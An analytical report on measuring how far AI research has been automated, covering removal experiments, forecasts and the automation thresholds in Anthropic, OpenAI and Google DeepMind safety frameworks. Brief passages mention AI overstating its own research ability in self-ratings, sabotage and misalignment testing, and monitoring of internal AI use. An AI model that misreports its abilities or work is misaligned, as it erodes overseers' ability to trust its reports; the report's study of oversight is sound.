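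This leaves open whether r is small because agents lack good ideas, or whether it was small only for the models of early 2026. Cunningham cited the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI was good at working through a long list of open problems and solving the easiest ones. AI has since gone far beyond the easiest problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof used a completely new construction.

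These results are strong evidence that AI can make more than shallow improvements, but weaker evidence about whether it could run a research programme alone. Mathematicians had already stated the problems, and a computer can check a formal proof, which gives an agent a reliable signal that most AI research lacks. Errors can also spread when one result depends on another. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It also revised fourteen others.

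### Losing one person and losing everyone

Companies sometimes lose people suddenly and permanently. Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022) uses German employment records to study 34,000 unexpected worker deaths. On average, the remaining workers' wages rose and they became more likely to stay. This suggests that employers couldn't easily replace the dead worker from outside and relied more on their existing staff.

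Colleagues in the same occupation as the dead worker gained, because they could take over some of the work. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell, which suggests that their own work had become less valuable. In the terms used earlier, the colleagues who gained were substitutes for the person who died, and those whose wages fell were complements.

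Studies of scientists come closer to measuring research output. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 leading life scientists died early and unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, looked at whole fields. After a star scientist's death, collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

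None of these effects can be scaled up to estimate the loss from removing everyone, because after each death other people took over some of the work, moved into the field or trained a successor. Suppose any one of five researchers can choose a laboratory's research directions in the time available. Losing one of them doesn't reduce output, so adding up five separate losses gives zero, but losing all five stops the work unless the AI can choose the directions. Because studies of single deaths measure how well people replace each other, they don't show how well AI would replace everyone, which determines the human-removal loss.

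OpenAI has surveyed its staff about a larger removal of humans. Of the 101 people surveyed for its November report, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, this implies that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, an uplift of 1.67×. At parity, respondents should be willing to give up the whole team, so the median answer suggests that they thought AI was still well short of parity. Losing 40% of a team is also a much milder test than losing all of it, because the remaining 60% could still do whatever the agents couldn't.

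## Whether the thresholds can be detected in advance

Guesses like those of OpenAI's staff suggest that a company hasn't reached parity yet, but they don't show when it will. If people recognise a threshold only after a company has crossed it, they have no time to prepare.

### Why a threshold could pass unnoticed

In her discussion of adequacy in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it. Companies' incentives support this argument. If an AI could make 1% of a company's usual progress by itself, the company would lose 99% of a quarter's progress by running a three-month test without people, and would learn only that its AI was a very bad replacement for its staff.

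A company loses less progress by running the test at later thresholds. If the uplift is 2.5×, AI at parity would make just over 40% of the usual progress alone, so the company would lose almost 60% of a quarter's progress. At supremacy it would lose none, because output would rise. Supremacy is therefore the threshold a company is most likely to discover for itself, and by then it has normally passed the other two.

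Measuring uplift may not help detect the thresholds in advance. In the three-step project described earlier, uplift stayed at 3.2× while the human-removal loss fell from 100% to zero. Uplift also gets harder to measure as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it, as METR found in its second trial.

People outside the companies see even less. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which describes a July 2025 workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, an internal model three months ahead of public models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. Toner and colleagues add that companies may hold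 back their best models for longer as automated research becomes more important to competition. In the scenario that worries them most, research accelerates enormously in secret, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate in the world.

Even complete data might not show in advance whether a threshold is near. Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off, and each group could explain away evidence for the other view. For example, models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer. A rising share of automated tasks is also ambiguous. It might mean that the rest will soon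 follow, or that companies have so far automated only the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

This objection is weaker against experiments that remove people, because these experiments measure what is in dispute. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI about whether automated research would cause an explosion in AI progress, also conclude that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

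### Removing people in stages

A company could learn something about the human-removal loss without dismissing everyone. It could keep agent hours fixed, cut human hours in steps, record output at each step and extrapolate to zero human hours.

Keeping agent hours fixed is important because adding agents can also lower the number of human hours per agent hour. That is the only reason the ratio fell steeply at OpenAI during 2026, and the company's people were still there to help the agents.

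Extrapolation is the weak point of the method. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 agent hours and 100 human hours a week and produces 100 units of research. Agents account for 60 units, and each human hour adds 0.4. The middle column of the table shows what happens as the laboratory cuts human hours. The right-hand column is for an otherwise identical laboratory where people must spend two hours a week checking which results are real. Agents can't do this checking, and unchecked results are worthless.

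| Human hours per week | Output if agents can do every task | Output if people must do the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 25 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 62 | 62 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 30.2 |
| 0 | 60 | 0 |

Both laboratories produce the same results as human work is reduced to two hours, and extrapolating those results in a straight line to zero hours gives a human-removal loss of 40%. That is correct for the laboratory where agents can do every task, but the true loss is 100% for the one where people must do the checking. If the AI-removal loss were 60%, the first laboratory would be past parity and the second would not have reached adequacy.

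The essential task stays hidden because a sensible manager cuts the least valuable hours first. If the laboratory cut hours at random, half of the checking would disappear along with half of everything else, and output at the 50-hour step would be 40 instead of 80. The laboratory could also hand agents one whole kind of task at a time. This could still miss two checks that back each other up, since losing one might do no harm while the other remained.

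There is some evidence that the last few minutes of human time are unusually valuable. In the spring 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt describes giving agents two very large software projects with an hour or two of written guidance. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He still expected that a person could help a lot by spending 15 minutes giving tips every day or so, because the agents made mistakes that were obvious even to someone who hardly knew the project. Fifteen minutes is about 3% of a working day, so an experiment that stopped cutting human time at 5% of the original hours could miss much of the loss. He also found that the agents weren't very good at using advice, which would reduce the value of those minutes.

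Each step also has to last long enough for the agents to use up the ideas that people left behind. If each of the eight levels in the table took three months, the experiment would last two years, and better models would arrive long before it ended. A company could avoid this delay by running eight teams in parallel with the same model and different amounts of human time.

### Laboratories without people and teams without AI

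A small laboratory with no people and a fixed computing budget would test the bottom row of the table directly. The closest test so far is AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from the summer of 2026. It asked researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing and AI use to answer each one. The same researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

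The agents did all the engineering unaided. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviews of their drafts identified many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with hours left and more than half of the budget for AI use unspent.

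Failures like these could well stall a laboratory within weeks, which is what Cotra expected of AI research without people. The evidence is limited, though. The study covered two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced their work. A reader pointed out that the study tested both the model and the software that organised the agents' work, so better software might change the result.

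Six days is also too short to distinguish slow progress from none. A better test would run for several quarters and record progress in each. Agents that did well in the first quarter and achieved nothing in the third wouldn't be adequate, even if their total progress was high. The researchers could repeat the test with each new model, keeping the computing budget fixed so that they didn't mistake the effect of extra computing power for a better AI. They would need fresh starting code each time, because earlier agents would already have found the easy improvements. Even then, methods that work on small models can fail on large ones, and few companies would let unsupervised agents use enough computing power to find out.

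Long-term teams without AI would provide the other half of a parity test, and they would reduce a company's output only slightly. If 2% of its researchers gave up AI and the uplift was 2.5×, the company would lose 60% of their output, or 1.2% of its total. The loss could never exceed 2%, however large the uplift became. The team would also stay in practice, so it could help show whether a growing loss from removing AI came from better AI or from staff who had forgotten how to work without it.

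Keeping such a team representative is harder. Ambitious researchers may refuse to join, and those who do join would still use methods and tools that colleagues had developed with AI. A team of twenty might also have a good or bad year by chance. The team's output would therefore give only a rough estimate of what people could produce without AI, which is useful for detecting parity but irrelevant to adequacy.

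Companies could also track how often people intervene in an agent's work, which is much cheaper. The rate could fall because the agent needs less help, but also because people are supervising less closely or handing over easier tasks. Even when the rate is low, a project can depend heavily on people. If they intervene in one of every 50 tasks, they intervene ten times in a 500-task project, and any of those interventions may be essential. A company could learn more by randomly withholding some interventions on low-stakes tasks to see whether the agent recovers.

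### Metrics that companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They don't use the two removal losses, but most of their metrics are relevant to at least one of the losses. The table combines three metrics that concern misbehaviour by AI systems.

| Metric | What it would show | Who holds the data | Loss it informs |
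|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | What AI can do alone | Anyone who runs the tests | Human-removal loss on those tasks |
| Scores of people, AI and mixed teams | How much each group adds | Whoever runs the trial | Both losses on those tasks |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress, whatever its cause | Companies, with outside estimates | Neither directly |
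| Staff surveys | How much help people think they get | Companies | AI-removal loss |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps choose research priorities and training runs | Companies | Human-removal loss |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people now mostly direct and check AI | Companies | Human-removal loss, indirectly |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How much human review improves it | Companies | Human-removal loss |
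| Sabotage tests, misalignment tests and real incidents | How much checking AI needs | Companies and some outside testers | Human-removal loss, if people do the checking |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether companies need fewer people | Companies, and partly public | Human-removal loss, probably late |
| Uses of computing power | How much goes to AI that does research work | Companies, with outside estimates | AI-removal loss, indirectly |
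| Computing's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Companies | Both, but only for small changes |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Where a company still requires people | Companies | Human-removal loss under current policy |

The easiest metrics to publish aren't the most useful for detecting adequacy. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys, which mainly inform the AI-removal loss, as highly feasible and not very sensitive. They rate data on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, which would reveal more about whether AI could manage alone, as difficult to collect and highly sensitive. The public will therefore probably hear much more about the AI-removal loss than about adequacy.

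Headcount could even be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since AI makes each remaining researcher more productive. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it no longer needed any. They also warn that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, and that companies might understate how much they have automated to avoid government intervention.

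A broader version of the spending metric, mentioned in a footnote, would cover the whole supply chain and measure how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in that chain. This is close to Cotra's question about self-sufficient AI, but the broader metric has the same limitation as any other spending share.

Toner and colleagues divide their indicators into those likely to change before companies automate research and those likely to change afterwards. They put tests of capability in the early group, and spending, hiring and the size of the tasks companies hand to AI in the late group. One of their more useful suggestions is to compare the computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI with that used for experiments designed mainly by people, which would show how far managers trust AI's judgement. Another is to watch whether researchers keep taking on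 new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people may remain necessary even as AI takes over most of today's tasks.

For capability tests, Toner and colleagues describe a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, generating ideas, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they thought there might be little data on those until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs.

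That may not be a reliable warning, because the milestones may not be equally far apart. Companies can easily check whether code runs, which makes it much easier to train AI on engineering than on choosing a research programme. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. If he was right, fast progress through the engineering milestones would make the final milestone look closer than it was.

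### Where human work remains

A more detailed list of research tasks could show which still depend on people. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes one, modelled on a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 jobs. It sorts more than sixty tasks into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running systems, analysing results and communicating them. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A rating of 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and 4 means it does most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises.

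OpenAI used these categories to sort the text that its coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but planning remained minimal. This suggests that people still make most of the decisions, though the amount of text is a poor measure of decision-making because an agent might need thousands of lines to build an experiment and only one sentence to recommend cancelling it.

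Average ratings can mislead badly. Suppose AI scores 5 on 59 of sixty tasks and 0 on the other, which is essential. The average is 4.9, yet the human-removal loss is 100%. Another AI that scores 4 on every task has a lower average but may be able to keep some research going alone. Chan and colleagues similarly note that their metrics might barely change when AI takes over the last human bottleneck, even if progress then speeds up dramatically. In the sixty-task example, the average would rise only from 4.9 to 5.

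The lowest rating is more informative than the average, but it isn't decisive. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to write summary memos if they can share information in other ways, so a task could stay at zero without slowing progress. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of today's tasks would miss.

The ratings are subjective, and in Anthropic's version Claude produces them. An October 2026 Epoch AI article on whether AI can automate AI research yet is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is a good reason to have people check a sample of such ratings.

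### Forecasts as a substitute

Forecasters can combine all of these signs without waiting for a removal experiment, but their judgements can change quickly, as they did in 2026. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she had raised her estimate in case progress was speeding up.

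Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative and that she now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's test suite was also running out of difficult tasks, so the best available measure was becoming less precise just as AI approached the range forecasters cared about. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

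Cotra also began to doubt that time horizons would mean much beyond a few weeks. Debugging a single error is hard to divide among colleagues, but a year-long project usually consists of many shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others did the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because even well-organised projects benefit from people who understand the whole.

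Her expected time horizon more than quadrupled, but her estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 hardly moved. She had put it at 10%, other forecasters had told her this was a bit high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right again. She explained that research also requires judgement and creativity, where AI still seemed worse than people. But she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out full automation that year.

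Greenblatt's estimates have moved in both directions. In early 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He cut this to about 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), partly because he doubted that AI would soon do month-long tasks reliably. By spring 2026 he had raised it to slightly below 30%, after several models exceeded his expectations. He had also expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were around 20 times as long.

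He calls his numbers unstable, and they depend on much more than trends. A reader discussing *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) calculated that the latest trend moved the date when AI could reliably complete month-long tasks only about six months closer, yet the median for full automation had moved two years closer. The AI Futures Project also shortened its forecasts in early 2026, partly because METR's revised method showed a faster trend.

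Extrapolation is difficult even when the measurements are sound. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on three of the measures had clearly sped up since 2023, so a single straight line did poorly. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models worked best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, and their long-run forecasts can differ widely. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

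Forecast timelines have mostly shortened since, as the AI Futures Project's autumn update shows. There may also be less time between thresholds than the published medians suggest. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at virtually all remote work are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the second milestone only about 1.75 years later, so someone who noticed parity a year late would have lost more than half of the expected interval. His medians are further apart because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up.

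Forecasts can also differ because they concern different events. In *Import AI 455*, in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a probability of more than 60% for fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, by which he meant that a leading model could train its own successor autonomously. An AI could do that by repeating its developer's current methods with more computing power, and might make much slower progress than a company with people. Greenblatt's 26% was for removing everyone and losing only about 5% of the pace. Clark is probably more optimistic too, since he thinks most AI progress comes from unglamorous engineering that AI can increasingly do, but the different definitions could account for much of the gap.

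Forecasters may disagree about whether a threshold was reached even after the event. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that OpenAI's goal in March was an "autonomous AI research intern" by September. When the company announced success in September, it called the system "automated" and defined it as working under human direction. *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (Gear Live, 2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded the result.

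FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, then estimated a 43% chance that the announcement satisfied a question requiring an autonomous system. The figure mainly reflected doubt about the word "autonomous". The argument could have been avoided with a question about how much output OpenAI loses on a fixed set of projects when people stop helping, but somebody would have had to run that test.

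## How company safety frameworks use such thresholds

A safety framework is a company's public statement of which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when its models have them. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for stronger precautions once AI research is automated, so each company has had to decide what would count as automated. The companies don't use Cotra's terms, but some of their thresholds resemble a removal test.

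### The thresholds in each framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has one threshold that the company can reach in two ways. The first is full substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times the cost. At that limit, if salaries make up a third of research spending, research would continue at full speed but cost 2.3 times as much. The human-removal loss would then be zero when measured per year but 57% when measured per dollar.

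A "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress would also meet Anthropic's threshold. Its models' overall capabilities would have to improve at twice the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

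OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if a model worked as a superhuman research agent, or if it made progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. At that speed, an improvement like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the April 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach.

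Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. As in Forethought's milestone, "any" could mean one team at a time or all of them at once.

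| Threshold | What the company compares |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Its research with and without human researchers |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress now with past progress, and with expected progress without AI |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers using the model with the same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman agent) | AI with human scientists |
| OpenAI, Critical (fivefold speed) | Progress now with progress in 2024 |
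| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress now with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A team's work with and without its people |

No company uses adequacy or parity as a threshold. Full substitution requires the human-removal loss to be about zero, so a company would normally reach adequacy and parity first. The acceleration thresholds could be reached much earlier, even before adequacy, because they don't depend on what AI can do alone.

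Companies would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold first. If an assistant at most doubles a researcher's output, a 2× uplift would be enough to meet it. Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic in mid-2026 was about 2.5×, so a company in Anthropic's position might already have met OpenAI's High threshold but not its own.

### What each threshold triggers

At High, OpenAI requires stronger security controls meant to prevent theft of the model. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard.

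Google DeepMind recommends stricter security at its acceleration level and even stricter security at its automation level, where it would also isolate the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Before releasing a model at either level, or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It can continue developing the model without one. It may accept weaker security than it recommends if rivals protect similar models no better.

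Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals and a public report on the risks. If the public report leaves out information needed to judge those risks, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a fuller version and publish comments.

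Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if only careful companies paused, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advances.

Only OpenAI's framework therefore contains a general requirement to stop. How long a stop would last is unclear, because OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. The nearest precedent is in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra the same month. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, to prepare, the company had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and that in August its largest planned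 run of that kind was still on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold test would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That estimate is roughly right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace contain 35 months of progress, but three months would contain only 15. The post also objects that OpenAI never defines a generation of improvement, which makes the test hard to apply. This is a serious problem because the framework is supposed to track only risks the company can measure.

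The post instead proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily, but METR's tests were already running out of difficult tasks at horizons of about 12 hours.

### The judgement on Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding its thresholds hard to apply. An earlier version of its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although its policy didn't yet call for one.

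Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth of AI's capabilities or researchers' productivity. On 2 April the company clarified that it meant capabilities.

Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy, but the two readings could have led to opposite conclusions that month. In its March survey, research staff had estimated that their output with Mythos Preview was around four times what it would be without it. Even if they greatly overestimated, their productivity could easily have doubled.

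The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, also came out in April. Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace of progress. Its reason, in the passage Kwa quotes, was that AI was mainly speeding up "engineering execution rather than research judgment". That supports the conclusion, since other steps remain bottlenecks when engineering gets faster, but it doesn't show how far the pace fell short of doubling.

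To check the conclusion, an outsider would need to know how fast Anthropic's models had improved before AI helped, how fast they were improving in April, and how much of the difference AI had caused. Public benchmark scores give some idea of the first two. Estimating the third requires internal records of computing power, staff and how researchers use AI. Kwa couldn't assess Anthropic's reasoning because the company hadn't published its method.

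He could still criticise the threshold because, by the rough formula he takes from Greenblatt, it might not trigger until researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. The policy may be even less sensitive, because it concerns overall progress, which also comes from larger training runs. If algorithms account for 60% to 80% of overall progress, they would have to improve 2.25 to 2.7 times as fast to double it. By the same formula, researchers would then have to be 4.4 to 6 times as productive.

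Anthropic could reply that a doubling of capabilities is the right thing to measure. The danger is that models will improve faster than people can make them safe, and very productive researchers don't create that danger if progress hardly speeds up. This is a good defence of the definition, but a company that waits for the doubling may have little time left to prepare. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements.

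By October, Anthropic appeared much closer to the threshold. METR's findings imply that its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and about 1.7 times as fast as they would have without AI. Both figures are slightly below the doubling that the policy requires, but they are uncertain enough that Anthropic could already have passed it.

METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. It runs until October 2025, when AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers, so METR's comparison could understate the acceleration relative to a period without AI. But METR used an average as its baseline, while the policy uses the fastest sustained period, so the comparison could also overstate the acceleration as the policy measures it.

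OpenAI's threshold for fully automated research appears to be further off. In September, OpenAI was still working towards an automated researcher that people would supervise, and wrote that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. According to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had examined.

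### Growth in computing power and the question of cause

One advantage of a comparison with the past is that it doesn't require imagining a company without its AI. But AI companies buy more chips every year, and faster growth in computing power can speed up progress without help from AI.

In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81×. The table extends the example to three other cases and assumes, for simplicity, that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on the growth in computing power.

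| Case | Gain from computing power | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain | Rate relative to the past | Rate relative to the same year without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 | 1 |
| Many more chips, no help from AI | 27× | 3× | 81× | 2 | 1 |
| AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 | 2 |
| The same help from AI, but no new chips | 1× | 27× | 27× | 1.5 | 3 |

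An outsider who saw only the combined gain couldn't tell whether a company had bought many more chips or its AI had tripled the pace of algorithmic progress. If AI still tripled that pace but the supply of chips stopped growing, the AI-removal loss would be 67%, but overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as in the past, which is below Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic therefore asks how much of the acceleration is due to AI, as opposed to extra staff, chips or general productivity. Answering this again requires a counterfactual estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Anthropic's wording lowers the burden of proof, though, because the company has to find only that AI's role is plausible. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds also require causation, with the phrases "causing" and "resulting in", but the companies don't specify how they would establish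 it.

A threshold that ignored the cause of acceleration would be easier for outsiders to check. It might trigger when a company had only opened a huge data centre, but safety work could fall behind in that case too, so this wouldn't obviously be a false alarm. The best argument for considering cause is that acceleration from automated research may lead to further acceleration, whereas acceleration from a single large chip purchase probably won't.

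### Proposals for outside measurement

All three companies judge for themselves whether they have reached their thresholds. A review of the latest Google DeepMind framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that it improves on its predecessor but still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The company argues that its own data are especially useful here because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into automating AI research. That is probably right, but it is also a reason to let outsiders see the data.

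OpenAI has called for a legal duty to track progress towards recursive self-improvement. It set out its plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in June 2026, and wrote in September that it and other companies should have to make this tracking public. The plan gives a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. CAISI would treat self-improvement as an urgent priority and develop standards for independent assessments that keep policymakers informed, according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* extends the idea to common measurements between countries.

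The summary also points out that the plan doesn't make clear what should happen if tests suggest that a model is too dangerous to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan presents its duties as a list, although they form a sequence in which the most important steps depend on others that OpenAI doesn't mention. For example, companies can't publish comparable figures on self-improvement until somebody has decided what they should measure.

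That choice would largely determine how useful the law was. If companies had to report only how much code their agents write or how long those agents run, the public would learn about the use of AI but very little about either removal loss. A requirement to publish the rate of progress, the growth in computing power and the method for separating AI's contribution would have let outsiders check the Mythos Preview judgement.

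Some of this information is sensitive, so governments may prefer to send in evaluators. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic showed that this can work, although the public still couldn't see the most informative evidence. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. OpenAI says their task is to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their work could show whether OpenAI is ready for a threshold, but not necessarily how close the threshold is.

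Measurement is also only one possible response. In August, Clark (2026) described 23 policy ideas for automated AI research in *Import AI 468*, grouped into seven categories. Besides transparency, they include building government expertise, developing technology to verify what AI companies are doing, and preparing for international cooperation. The policies in one category would extend the US lead in AI to give the country more time to manage the risks.

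### A wait before the next model

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would like AI development to slow down. Kahn reported in September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown even as the company described its progress towards self-improving AI. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause, but his proposal would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

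The wait would be easier to apply than the thresholds in the safety frameworks, because regulators would only have to decide whether one model was much stronger than another, which they could test. They wouldn't need to estimate how fast the company would progress without AI or without people. They would still have to define "much stronger", and companies might respond by building models in smaller steps that each fell just short of the definition.

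The wait would also delay research more as AI contributed more to it, so it would slow an accelerating loop most when the loop was strongest. If a new model would make research 1.2 times as fast, a company that waited 90 days to use it would lose about 18 days of work at its existing pace. If the model would double the pace, the company would lose 90 days. Companies would therefore gain the most from breaking the rule when the loop was strongest. The wait probably couldn't work without the inside evaluators, because the government would need to monitor how companies use models they haven't released.

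Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large AI companies can afford evaluators and long risk assessments more easily than small ones can, so the plan could protect them from competition. But it would also restrict the leading companies, since they are the most likely to have a much stronger model that they can't yet use.

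How far the objection applies therefore depends on which companies the law would cover. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and exempting companies well behind the leaders would partly address the objection. But a company that was behind could catch up quickly if it automated its research, so the exemption would have to depend on how fast its models were improving as well as how good they already were.
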